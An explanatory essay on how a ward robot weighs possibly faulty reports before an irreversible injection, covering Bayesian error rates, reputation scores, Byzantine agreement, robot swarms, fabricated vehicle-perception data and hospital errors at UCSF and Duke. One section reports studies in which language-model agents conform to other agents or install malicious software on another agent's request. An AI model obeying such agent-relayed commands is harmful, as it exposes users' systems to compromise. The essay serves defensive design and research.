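Evidence of reliability usually comes as error rates, which are easy to misread. Suppose the hospital has accepted an organ for 10% of the patients R asks about. S answers "yes" for 95% of the patients with an accepted organ and, wrongly, for 5% of the patients without one. Out of 1,000 patients, S would answer "yes" for 95 of the 100 with an accepted organ and 45 of the 900 without one. A "yes" is therefore right in 95 of 140 cases, or about 68% of the time.

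| | S says "yes" | S says "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ accepted | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No organ accepted | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 patients for whom S says "yes", 95 have an accepted organ, so a "yes" is right about 68% of the time. Patients without an accepted organ are nine times as common as those with one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false "yes" answers. A "no" is right for 855 of 860 patients, or 99.4%. R should therefore trust S's "no" far more than its "yes".

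The same calculation follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

chance that a "yes" is right = (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.68

A designer can use the formula to see which improvements are worth making.

| Patients with an accepted organ | "Yes" when true | "Yes" when false | Chance that a "yes" is right |
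|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 100% | 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 95% | 1% | 91% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% |

Even if S never missed an acceptance again, its "yes" would be hardly more trustworthy. Reducing how often S wrongly says "yes" for patients without an accepted organ from 5% to 1% raises the chance that a "yes" is right to 91%. For a "yes" to be right 99% of the time, S could wrongly say "yes" for only about one in 940 of those patients.

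The share of patients with an accepted organ matters just as much, and it depends on when R asks. If R asks about everyone on the ward every night, the share may be 1%, and most "yes" answers will be false. If R asks only about patients the surgical team has already called in, the share may be 50%, and the same softbot's "yes" will be right 95% of the time. Even if the error rate a supplier measured at one hospital holds at another, a "yes" may be much less likely to be true there.

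An average error rate can also hide the cause of the errors. All 45 false answers might come from patients with a provisional yes, whose entries S translates as "accepted". S would then be wrong about all of those patients and right about all the others without an organ. If R could read the original entries, it could tell the two groups apart, and the 68% figure would apply to neither.

The 68% applies only to the moment when S answers. If acceptances last ten hours on average, as in the earlier example, an answer that was true at one o'clock has a 70% chance of still being true at half past four. The chance that R's message was right and still is would then be 0.68 × 0.70, or about 48%. A second report might raise this, but only if its errors are independent of S's. How high the probability must be before R may act depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

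### Scores based on past reports

S's error rates have to come from somewhere. In *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a simple way to turn a record of past reports into a score:

score = (correct reports + 1) ÷ (correct reports + wrong reports + 2)

After 18 correct reports and 2 wrong ones, S scores 19 ÷ 22, or about 0.86. This is lower than the raw proportion of 0.90 because the formula initially treats every possible accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A source with no record therefore scores 0.5. Each report changes how likely each accuracy is. The resulting probabilities form a *beta distribution*, and the score is its average.

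The spread is worth keeping along with the score. After 20 reports, there is a 95% chance that S's true accuracy lies between about 0.70 and 0.97, if the starting assumption is reasonable. After 180 correct reports and 20 wrong ones, the score rises only to 0.90, but the range narrows to about 0.85 to 0.93. A hospital that required 95% accuracy could therefore rule S out after 200 reports, but not after 20.

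Old reports may be poor evidence of how a softbot behaves now if its supplier updated it last week. Jøsang and Ismail therefore include a forgetting factor, which gives each report less weight as newer ones arrive. With a factor of 0.9, the oldest of 20 reports counts for about 14% as much as the newest. But R's estimate then depends on fewer reports and changes sharply after each error.

A single score for all of S's reports can mislead badly. Suppose 18 of the 20 reports were correct "no" answers about patients without an offer, and the other two were incorrect "yes" answers. S still scores 0.86, although it has never given a correct "yes". In the example with 1,000 patients, a softbot that always said "no" would be right 90% of the time but useless for finding out which patients have been offered a kidney. R should therefore keep separate scores for "yes" and "no" answers.

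#### A good record on easy questions

Dastani and colleagues suggest that an agent can build trust in a source by asking it a question whose answer the agent already knows. In their example, an agent wants to learn an interest rate from one of three web services. It knows the current exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, so it first asks each service for that rate. A service that gives the wrong rate loses the agent's trust. If a service gives the right rate, the agent trusts it on the whole topic of financial information, including interest rates.

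This saves effort, but it works only if the topic is a good guide to reliability. A service might copy exchange rates from a live feed but have its interest rates typed in by hand once a month. Within the topic of "patient records", S could similarly be excellent at reporting which bed a patient is in, which is one field in one table, and poor at reporting whether an organ is coming, which involves a conditional answer, an ambiguous form and a pending laboratory test.

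Easy questions can raise S's overall score well above its accuracy on hard ones. If 90% of R's questions are easy, and S gets 99% of those right but only half of the hard ones, its overall accuracy is 94%. When R asks a hard question, such as whether P's acceptance still stands, the relevant figure is 50%. The record is also likely to over-represent easy questions, because they are easier to check. R finds out immediately if P isn't in the bed that S named, but it may never learn that an acceptance S reported in March was really a provisional yes.

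Dastani and colleagues also assume that the service has nothing to gain by appearing trustworthy. An attacker who controls a softbot can answer easy questions correctly for months to earn a high score, then lie once about something important. To guard against ordinary overconfidence, a hospital can check a random sample of S's answers about organ offers, each with the surgeon who made the decision, and score S only on those answers, but this won't catch an attacker who waits until one particular night to lie.

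### Do LLM agents believe each other too readily?

If R's planner is a language model, it may not use any of these calculations. How readily it believes S depends on its training and prompt, and several experiments from 2025 found that this readiness is poorly matched to the evidence.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Zhiyuan Weng, Guikun Chen and Wenguan Wang tested how models respond to other agents' answers. In one arrangement, the other agents answered earlier questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer to the current one. A source with a good record on easy questions might fail in the same way. The models tended to conform, and how strongly they did so depended on the length of the shared history and the number of agents who agreed. Because the models faced a group, the results probably overstate how far they would follow a single softbot.

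In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield had models discuss their answers with each other. Discussion sometimes made the answers less accurate, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, and models often gave up a correct answer after reading another model's faulty reasoning. A fluent explanation from S might therefore persuade R's planner when a bare "accepted" would not, even though the explanation adds no evidence about the kidney.

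A security study found very high rates of compliance, but with commands rather than factual claims. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Matteo Lupinacci and colleagues tried to get models to install malicious software. In the revised version of the paper, 94.4% of 18 models did so after a direct malicious prompt, and 100% did so when the request came from another agent. On those figures, nearly all the models were easy to compromise by either route. The first version, which tested 17 models, reported 41.2% for direct prompts and 82.4% for requests from other agents, so the revision gives much weaker evidence that models trust other agents more than users.

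Other results point the opposite way. In 2025, Dharshan Kumaran, Stephen Fleming and colleagues published an experiment that closely resembles R's situation with S. A model chose between two answers to a factual question, such as what a city's latitude is. It then received advice, supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy such as 70%, and gave a final answer. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview kept their first answer more often when they could see it than when the researchers hid it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed with it. The same model can thus change its answer too rarely or too often, depending on what is in its prompt.

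Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2025) that models trained only to resist misleading arguments became worse at accepting valid corrections. Training on both misleading arguments and valid corrections worked better. A planner trained only to resist might reject S's false report of an acceptance, but also S's true report that the surgeon had withdrawn.

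The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, so their rates may not hold for current models. The newest models in Zhao and colleagues' reservation test responded to a clear sign of doubt, but S's message about P contains no such sign.

Even when the model is told how reliable S is, it may ignore the figure. A hospital can test its own planner by running R in a simulated ward, where S sends a mixture of true and false acceptances with different stated error rates. If R's planner accepts a "yes" equally often at stated false-yes rates of 1% and 20%, it isn't using the rate, and ordinary software should calculate the probability instead.

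## Settling conflicting reports from several agents

R may get conflicting reports about P's kidney from several agents. Suppose that at half past four, S and the softbots of the pharmacy and the operating theatre all report that a kidney is coming, but the laboratory's softbot reports that the crossmatch has failed, so no kidney is coming. R has three reports against one and needs a way to decide between them.

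The 2006 paper with the intensive-care scenario didn't deal with conflicting reports, but its lead author later did. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) describe an *adjudicator*, an agent that collects reports from other agents, decides what to believe and gives people a recommendation with its reasons. They expect the reports to conflict almost always.

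### The adjudicator and the building

The adjudicator assigns each claim one of four levels of belief, based on what it thinks the other agents believe. An agent "withholds" if it believes neither the claim nor its opposite.

| Level | What the adjudicator needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least one other agent believes the claim |
| 2 | Level 1, and believing the claim is at least as reasonable as withholding |
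| 3 | Level 2, and believing the claim is at least as reasonable as believing its opposite |
| 4 | Every agent believes the claim |

Other things being equal, one belief counts as more reasonable than another if more agents hold it.

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the method with a military squad that has heard that terrorists are preparing an attack in a former hospital. Civilians may also be inside, and the squad wants to know whether it may destroy the building. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, a principle for judging actions with both good and bad effects. The doctrine permits an act only if the act is not forbidden in itself, its net benefit exceeds a threshold, the agent intends only the good effects, and the bad effects are not the means to the good ones. Only the net-benefit condition depends on who is inside. Destroying the building meets it if terrorists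 are inside and no civilians are.

A high-altitude drone detects nobody. A low-altitude drone has a software fault and reports that somebody is both inside and not inside, which the adjudicator treats as withholding. A soldier's wall-penetrating radar then detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. The squad repairs the low-altitude drone, which looks through a window and finds that the men are civilians and the "weapon" is a car engine. Its new report replaces the faulty one.

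The adjudicator ends with a level 3 belief that the benefit condition fails, so it advises against destroying the building. Bringsjord and colleagues used no real drones. They implemented part of the reasoning in a theorem prover, which took about three to four seconds for each agent's report.

### Testing the rule

The formula for "more reasonable" is weaker than a head count. It requires that every agent with one belief be matched by an agent with the other, but the same agent can match all of them, so one believer can match ten opponents. A claim reaches level 3 as soon as one agent believes it, and so does its opposite if a different agent believes that. After the radar's report, the adjudicator would believe equally strongly that the benefit condition holds and that it fails.

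A designer could fix this by requiring a different agent for each match, so that the rule counts distinct agents. The corrected rule would still not reproduce all the published levels.

| Latest report | Published level for "the condition fails" | Count, if a tie is enough | Count, if a tie is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| High drone: nobody inside | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty low drone: contradiction | 2 | 3 | 1 |
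| Radar: two attackers | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Repaired low drone: civilians | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two drones in the final two-to-one majority also disagree about why the condition fails. The high drone's report implies that the building is empty, while the repaired drone's report implies that civilians are inside. If the adjudicator dropped the high drone's report, which both other agents contradict, it would have one agent on each side and no majority. The advice not to destroy the building would still be sound, because the squad has to establish the benefit before it acts. But the same count could have been dangerous if the adjudicator had used it to conclude that an action was safe.

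Voting on each detail separately doesn't help. Two of the three agents report that somebody is inside, two report no attackers, and two report no civilians. In this example everybody inside is either an attacker or a civilian, so the three majority votes contradict each other even though each agent's own report is consistent.

Dietrich and List proved that no rule for combining judgements can satisfy a certain set of reasonable conditions. Bringsjord and colleagues anticipate an objection based on such results. They reply that their agents must also supply arguments, so the adjudicator can set aside a claim when another agent has a stronger argument against it. That would work well for the building, since a view through a window is probably better evidence than a radar outline. However, the four levels are defined only by who believes what, not by how strong the arguments are.

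In a related theorem, Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining preferences can meet certain conditions unless one voter is a dictator. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that their agents report claims and arguments as well as preferences, which is fair. They add that the adjudicator is itself a kind of dictator, a "philosopher king". This is less convincing, because Arrow's dictator is a voter who always gets his way, while the adjudicator only applies a rule to other agents' reports.

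Other critics might say that morality needs emotions or consciousness. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that logic can capture the structure of both without the machine having either. They concede more on perception, because their method starts only after something has turned sensor data into logical statements. This limit matters less for R, whose reports already arrive as records. Another complaint is that people must write the adjudicator's background knowledge by hand. Bringsjord and colleagues answer that they plan to connect the adjudicator to ontologies and knowledge graphs. It would then depend on shared databases too, and would need some way to judge their reliability.

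### What a second "yes" is worth

R can do better than counting if it knows how often each source is wrong. In the earlier example, one patient in ten had an accepted organ, S said "yes" for 95% of those patients and for 5% of the others, and a single "yes" was right 68% of the time. Suppose a second softbot has the same error rates and its errors are independent of S's. Of 1,000 patients, both softbots say "yes" for about 90 of the 100 with an accepted organ and for about 2 of the 900 without one. Two "yes" answers are therefore right about 97.6% of the time.

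The calculation is easier with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The odds start at 1 to 9. Each independent "yes" multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, and each independent "no" divides them by 19.

| Independent answers | Odds that the hospital has accepted | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One "yes" | 19 to 9 | 68% |
| Two "yes" | 361 to 9 | 97.6% |
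| One "yes", one "no" | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Two "yes", one "no" | 19 to 9 | 68% |

With these error rates, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin between the two sides, so a five-to-four majority counts for no more than a single "yes".

If the second softbot reads the same table as S and processes it in the same way, its "yes" adds no evidence and the chance stays at 68%. Suppose that S, the pharmacy's softbot and the theatre's softbot all copy one entry and answer "yes", while the laboratory's softbot, which is wrong 1% of the time whichever answer is true, answers "no". If R treats the three "yes" answers as independent, it calculates an 88% chance that a kidney is coming. If it counts the entry once, it gets the correct figure of 2%.

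Many sources are only partly independent. Two softbots might read separate records but share a fault that turns "provisional yes" into "accepted". If that fault causes a fifth of each softbot's false "yes" answers, always for the same patients, two "yes" answers are right about 90% of the time. If it causes four-fifths, they are right only 71% of the time, barely more often than a single "yes". These figures assume that the softbots miss real acceptances independently.

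A hospital can look for shared faults by auditing both softbots on the same patients. If their errors were independent, both softbots would wrongly answer "yes" for about two of 900 patients without an accepted organ. If the audit finds 36 such patients, the softbots share most of their errors. Provenance may not reveal a shared fault, because two programs can read different entries and still make the same mistake.

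A report can also return to the agent that first sent it. Suppose S tells R about the kidney, R tells the pharmacy's softbot, and S later finds the claim in the pharmacy's table. S may then count the table as a second source and become more confident, although it has no new evidence. To prevent this, each agent should pass on the original record number with the claim, and R should group reports by that number before weighing them.

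### How many agents are needed for agreement

If P's ward has several robots, they also have to act consistently with each other. Suppose a fault makes S send "accepted" to R and "withdrawn" to the pharmacy robot. Then R gets ready to inject while the pharmacy robot takes the drug away.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out how many agents it takes to prevent this. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any lieutenant may be a traitor who sends false messages. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. When messages are unsigned, so that the sender completely controls their contents, tolerating up to f faulty agents requires at least 3f + 1 agents in total. Tolerating one faulty agent therefore requires at least four agents, and tolerating two requires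 at least seven.

Three agents are too few even if only one is faulty. Suppose R receives "accepted" from S, and the pharmacy robot tells R that S sent it "withdrawn". Either S sent conflicting messages or the pharmacy robot is faulty, and R can't tell which. R must follow S in case S is working correctly. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy robot must follow whatever it received from S. If S is faulty and sent them different messages, the two robots do different things.

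Adding a fourth agent, such as a theatre robot, solves the problem. Each robot tells the other two what S told it, then takes the majority of the three values it has. If only the pharmacy robot is faulty, R has two correct values and one false one. If only S is faulty, the three robots end up with the same three values and reach the same answer. If there is no majority, they use a default they agreed on beforehand. The generals' default is to retreat, and R's should be to withhold the injection.

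Unforgeable signatures make this much easier. The pharmacy robot can show R the message that S signed, so R can see that S contradicted itself. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signed messages, the loyal agents can agree no matter how many traitors there are. A hospital that already signs its messages should use this method instead of adding robots to the ward to reach the number that unsigned messages require.

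The earlier rule that R needs f + 1 direct confirmations lets R infer that at least one correctly working agent supports the claim. The 3f + 1 rule ensures that all the working agents use the same value, but that value may be false. If S works perfectly but reads a wrong entry, every robot on the ward will agree that P should have the injection.

Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can guarantee only that all the processors use the same one. They therefore recommend several separate devices for important inputs, such as several radars in a missile defence system. For P, the surgeon's answer and the laboratory's result would be separate inputs, but reports from four robots that all listen to S would not. They also point out that a working device can give different answers if processors read it while its value is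 changing. For example, R might read the table just before the nurse corrects it at four, and the pharmacy robot might read it just after.

### Robot swarms that fine unusual reports

The adjudicator existed only in simulation, but researchers have used real robots to test ways of limiting faulty reports. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) used up to 24 small wheeled robots on a floor of black and white tiles. The swarm had to estimate the percentage of white tiles, which was 25%. Each robot wandered, checked the colour beneath it once a second, and exchanged data with robots within about 10 cm.

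The robots kept a shared log on a blockchain, a record that every robot copies and a majority must approve. A program in the log combined their estimates as follows.

1. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
2. When the program has as many estimates as there are robots, it averages them to get the swarm's first estimate.
3. In each later round, it discards any estimate more than 20 percentage points from the swarm's current one and averages the rest.
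4. Robots whose estimates it accepts get their 40 tokens back and share the tokens of those it rejected.

For example, if three robots in a swarm of 16 have their estimates rejected, the other 13 each get a refund and a bonus of about 9 tokens. Every robot also receives a small allowance at increasingly long intervals, so that all can take part at the start. A robot that keeps sending rejected estimates soon runs out of tokens and can rarely submit any more estimates.

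The median error was 0.6 percentage points when none of the 24 robots were faulty. It stayed below 2.2 points when nine of them always reported 0% white tiles, although the swarm took longer to settle on an answer. A plain average of nine zeros and fifteen correct estimates would be wrong by about 9 points. The median error stayed below 3 points in simulated swarms of up to 120 robots with a quarter of the robots faulty. Each setting had only five runs with real robots, but the 20 simulated runs gave similar results.

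The program never checks the floor, so it rewards estimates that are close to the swarm's, even if they are wrong. In one simulated run, two working robots sent inaccurate estimates before they had seen much of the floor, and then earned noticeably less than the other working robots. A subtler fault could also stay within the 20-point margin. If six of 24 robots always reported 10% and the rest correctly reported 25%, the program would accept and reward all of them, and the swarm's estimate would settle at about 21%. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that cleverer faulty robots could get around their rules, and that the method fails if more than half of the robots are faulty.

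The biggest problem for P is that the floor didn't change during the experiment. At four o'clock, the laboratory's softbot is the first to report that the kidney isn't coming. A program like this one would reject that report as unusual, fine the softbot, and reward the softbots still repeating the old answer. Strobel and colleagues suggest that a program for a changing environment would need to remove old estimates or detect changes. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) propose a more general version that designers can adapt to other kinds of observation. But a hospital would first need to decide when one new report should outweigh many old ones, and a token system doesn't determine that.

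### False objects in shared vehicle perception

Cars can share what their sensors detect, so that one car learns about a vehicle hidden behind a lorry. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when one car in the group sends false data, in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*. They simulated 300 attacks that added a fake vehicle and 300 that hid a real one, with three to five connected cars in each scene. The attacks' success rates depended on what the cars shared.

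| Data the cars share | Adding a false vehicle | Hiding a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw laser measurements | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Partly processed data | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The last row shows how the rule for combining reports can make one kind of lie more effective than another. When cars merge finished lists, any single report puts a vehicle on the list, so a false report can add a fake vehicle but can't remove a real one that an honest car has reported. R's rule of holding the injection after even a doubtful notice of withdrawal has a similar weakness.

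Zhang and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars in a mock city and ran the attacks on the recordings with Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scene, the attacker made a fake vehicle appear to cross the path of a car turning right, and Apollo stopped the car. In another, the attacker hid a vehicle coming from behind as a car pulled out of a parking space, and Apollo reported a collision.

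Their defence compares the cars' views of the same space. Each car shares a map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. If one car marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied, at least one is wrong. The receiving car merges the maps, leaving out the disputed areas but keeping its own observations, and checks the merged map against the list of detected objects. A listed vehicle is suspect if it is in an area that an honest car marks as free, and an occupied area is suspect if no listed vehicle is in it.

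The "unknown" label prevents a car from reporting an area as empty only because it couldn't see it. A single honest car with a clear view can expose a false vehicle, even if several other cars can't see the area. This is a better model for R than a vote, because a surgeon who knows about the withdrawal should count for more than three softbots with no information from after one o'clock.

Zhang and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 91.5%, with false alarms in less than 3% of cases. Their results for individual types of attack are lower, at about 81% to 84%, so a designer should not rely on the overall figure. In the recorded scenes, the defence detected the attacks at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. False alarms were more common for pedestrians, because a small error in a map matters more for a small object.

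The defence fails if no honest car can see the area. It can also detect a contradiction without showing which car is lying. A majority vote among the cars might identify the liar, but only if most of the cars are honest. An earlier defence that relied on voting had another weakness, because an attacker can send false data only to the victim and correct data to everyone else, so the other cars have nothing to object to. S showed the same fault when it sent "accepted" to R and "withdrawn" to the pharmacy robot, and the remedy is again to compare the messages.

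*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a newer attack that alters the position and orientation of objects in shared data while avoiding anomaly detection. The attacker observes the scene, predicts what will happen and plans a sequence of changes that leads the victim to drive unsafely. The paper also proposes a defence that examines individual objects and is better at detecting small, local changes. The map comparison may miss such changes because it ignores conflicts below a certain size to avoid false alarms.

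A false record on P's ward could involve just as small a change. If somebody changed "check again by 04:00" to "06:00", the new time would not contradict any other report about the kidney, and R would still treat the 01:00 acceptance as current at 04:30.

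## Checking a fact before an action that cannot be undone

R calculates the probability that a kidney is coming for P, such as 68% after one report or 97.6% after two independent ones. R still has to decide whether that is high enough to inject P, and whether to check with somebody first.

### How sure R must be

Let p be the probability that a kidney is coming. Compared with holding the drug back, the injection brings a gain of G if a kidney is coming and a loss of L if none is. On average, injecting is therefore worth:

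p × G − (1 − p) × L

Holding the drug back is worth zero on this scale, so R should inject only if the result is above zero. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > L ÷ (L + G)

If a wrong action loses 99 times what a right one gains, R must be more than 99% sure before it acts. Two independent "yes" reports make it only 97.6% sure, so it needs a third, which raises the odds to 6,859 to 9, or 99.9%.

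| Loss compared with gain | R must be surer than | Independent "yes" reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 17% | One |
| Equal | 50% | One |
| 9 times | 90% | Two |
| 99 times | 99% | Three |
| 999 times | 99.9% | Four |

The first row might suit fetching the drug, where a mistake wastes only a trip to the pharmacy. The ratio of 99 for the injection is invented, because the prescribing information gives no rate for the allergic reactions that make up much of the loss. Clinicians would have to choose the ratio, which affects how many reports are needed. If they set the loss at 30 times the gain, the threshold would be 96.8% and two reports would be enough.

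The official rule requires staff to be "absolutely certain" of the transplant. This corresponds to an infinite ratio, which no number of reports could satisfy. In practice, staff meet the rule by asking somebody who knows. The formula does not apply to actions that the hospital forbids whatever the data, such as ending H1's life support to obtain organs.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose R can phone someone who knows for certain whether a kidney is coming. If p is below the threshold, R would withhold the drug without the call. The call helps only if a kidney is coming, so it is worth p × G on average. If p is above the threshold, R would inject the drug without the call. The call helps only if no kidney is coming, so it is worth (1 − p) × L on average. R should call if that value is greater than the cost of the call plus any harm from the delay.

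| Chance that a kidney is coming | What R would do without calling | Value of the call, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold | 10% |
| 68% | Hold | 68% |
| 97.6% | Hold | 98% |
| 99.87% (three reports) | Inject | 13% |

These figures again assume that L is 99 times G. A call is most valuable when R is close to the threshold, but it is still worth making after three reports unless it does harm equal to more than 13% of the drug's benefit. Taking a minute of the surgeon's time is unlikely to do that much harm. Delay does little harm at four o'clock, but at five minutes to six it could lose the whole gain.

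### A check must be able to fail

The person R calls may also be wrong, so her answer changes the odds the same way a softbot's report does. If the surgeon answers wrongly 1% of the time, whichever answer is true, her "yes" multiplies the odds by 99. After a single report from S, her "yes" would raise the probability from 68% to 99.5%, which is above the threshold.

A check is informative only if it is less likely to pass when the record is wrong than when it is right. Calling a coordinator who reads "accepted" from S's screen does not change the odds that the record is right, because the coordinator would read out the same word if the entry were wrong. The check must also be sensitive to the error that matters. Even a perfect test of whether the syringe contains the right drug would not show whether P needs that drug.

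### The overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills instead of the correct one. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, made the case the focus of his book *The Digital Doctor* and described it in a 2015 Lean Blog interview, *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*.

A boy who came in for a colonoscopy regularly took one pill of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains how his doctor came to order far too many. A pharmacist had asked her to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg, which is one pill. She typed 160, but the system kept the unit from the original order and recorded 160 mg per kilogram of body weight. The new order came to one pill for every kilogram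 the boy weighed, which Salber puts at 38½ pills and Wachter rounds to 39. The error entered the record during a correction, after a pharmacist had already looked at the order.

What followed, in Wachter's account, was a series of chances to catch it.

1. The system showed the doctor an alert, which she ignored.
2. It showed the pharmacist an alert. The pharmacist was working in a cramped room with three others, amid alerts about other drugs, and ignored it too.
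3. A pharmacy robot that had cost $7 million picked the pills. Wachter thinks that a technician pouring them from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on.
4. A nurse who was covering an unfamiliar ward thought the order was strange. She considered asking the head nurse but decided against it because the head nurse was busy, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016).
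5. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system asked for 38 more.

The boy swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

The robot and the scanner both worked as designed. Each compared the pills with the order, so either could have caught a wrong drug or a missing pill, but neither compared the order with what the boy needed. Wachter says that at this stage the barcode's job is "to defend the order". A scan passes a wrong order as readily as a right one, so it should not have changed the nurse's opinion of the dose. But it reassured her, and she also knew that the order had already passed a doctor and a pharmacist.

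The alerts were more promising because they did appear when the order was wrong, but they failed because they also appeared on so many correct orders. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, Wachter says that physicians get 30,000 to 40,000 alerts a month and that the monitors in his hospital's intensive-care units produce 2.5 million. A check provides only weak evidence if it usually gives the same result for right and wrong orders, whether that result is a warning or a pass. A check also has the drawback of taking attention away from other checks.

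On P's ward, R does the jobs of both the pharmacy robot and the nurse. It should scan the syringe and P's wristband against the record that S sent, because that catches a wrong drug or a wrong patient. The scan will still pass if the record is wrong about the kidney. A limit that doesn't come from the order can easily catch some errors in it. The adult dose of P's drug is 20 mg, so R's software should block any larger injection, even if the order specifies one. It should do this rather than just raise an alert, because people ignore thousands of alerts and might ignore this one.

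### Blood types at Duke in 2003

The checks in San Francisco compared the wrong things. Ten years earlier, at Duke University Hospital, nobody compared the donor's blood type with the patient's until it was too late. Duke Health's *Chronology of Events Regarding Jesica Santillan* describes what happened.

On 6 February 2003, Carolina Donor Services, an organ procurement organisation, offered Duke a heart for a child on its list. The surgeon, James Jaggers, declined because that child wasn't ready for a transplant. He asked whether the heart and lungs might be available for another patient, 17-year-old Jesica Santillan. The coordinator called back and offered them. Jaggers remembered discussing the donor's height, weight, organ function and cause of death, but not the blood type. He assumed the organisation would not have released the organs unless they matched.

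Jaggers's assumption that an offer meant a match would have been safer for the patients the organisation had found itself. According to *RCA of transplant case reveals lack of redundancy*, the first two had blood type A, like the donor. Jaggers had named Santillan himself, so the offer for her was probably weaker evidence of a match than he supposed.

Another Duke surgeon travelled to the donor's hospital, examined the organs, reviewed the donor's papers and judged the organs to be of good quality. The operation began at about 4:50 the next afternoon. At about ten that night, after the surgeons had implanted the heart and lungs, Duke's laboratory called to say that the organs were incompatible with Santillan's blood type. She received a second transplant on 20 February and died two days later.

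The laboratory made the right comparison and got the right answer, but by then the surgeons had removed Santillan's own heart and lungs. Even an informative check has to finish before the action it is meant to prevent. P's crossmatch could fail in the same way if R gave the injection at ten to four and the result arrived at four.

Duke Health's *Duke Releases Letter to UNOS Concerning Jesica Santillan* (2003) identifies the critical failure as the absence of "positive confirmation" that the blood types were compatible. Jaggers had treated the offer as confirmation, although nobody had told him that the types matched. R should likewise not treat a lack of objections as a "yes".

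Duke then made three people responsible for the comparison. The transplant surgeon compares the donor's details with the hospital's own database, the transplant coordinator phones the procurement organisation, and the surgeon collecting the organs reads the donor's papers. The donor's blood type therefore reaches Duke by several routes, but the patient's may still come from a single Duke record. If that record is wrong, all three people would repeat the error.

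### The American rules on blood type

The national rules now specify who must check blood types, when, and against which sources. OPTN's *Proposal to Modify ABO Determination, Reporting* (2015) added a check for operations that begin before the organ arrives. Santillan's operation seems to have begun that way, since her surgeons waited for the organs to arrive before removing her own.

| When | Who | What they verify | Sources they may use |
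|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search for matching patients | The procurement organisation | The donor's blood type | At least two samples, drawn on separate occasions, with the same result |
| Before anaesthesia, if surgery starts before the organ arrives | Two licensed professionals | The expected donor and organ, the patient's identity, both blood types and their compatibility | For the donor's type, the original laboratory documents or the network's computer system; for the patient's identity, the wristband |
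| After the organ arrives and before surgeons connect it | The transplant surgeon and another licensed professional | That the blood types are compatible and this is the right organ for this patient | The patient's medical record, the network's computer system, or a signed statement that follows verification |

The timings come from OPTN's *Pre-Transplant Verification for All Recipients*, and the sources for the middle row come from OPTN (2016). A federal regulation also requires the surgeon and a second professional to verify the donor's blood type after the organ arrives. According to OPTN's *Policies*, the two hospital checks were last amended on 26 June 2025, as part of a revision of the rules on HIV.

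The two-sample rule guards against a mistake that rereading could not catch. If someone mislabels a tube of blood, two laboratories that test it will both report the wrong type, but a second sample drawn later could give a different result. Hospitals apply the same principle to patients. Kuhn (2026) announced in *Blood Bank Testing Update* that from May 2026 his hospital group would require a second, independently collected sample from anyone without a verified blood type on record.

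The checks in the operating theatre are weaker in one respect, because both professionals may take the donor's blood type from the network's computer system. If that entry is wrong, they will both confirm it. OPTN's *Avoiding ABO determination failures* warns that staff can assign a donor the wrong blood subtype by misinterpreting a laboratory result. Two people who check the patient against that wrong subtype are in the same position as two softbots that read the same table. A hospital can avoid this by having at least one of the professionals read the original laboratory documents, which the rules allow but don't require.

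### How often a second person catches the error

There is surprisingly little evidence that a second person catches many mistakes. The studies are mostly about nurses giving drugs, which is closer to P's injection than to blood typing. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one person checked and 2.12 when two did. At those rates, the second check prevents about one error per 1,160 medications. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. Whether it matters depends on L, because preventing one error in 1,160 is worthwhile if the error could kill somebody but may not be if it would delay a vitamin tablet.

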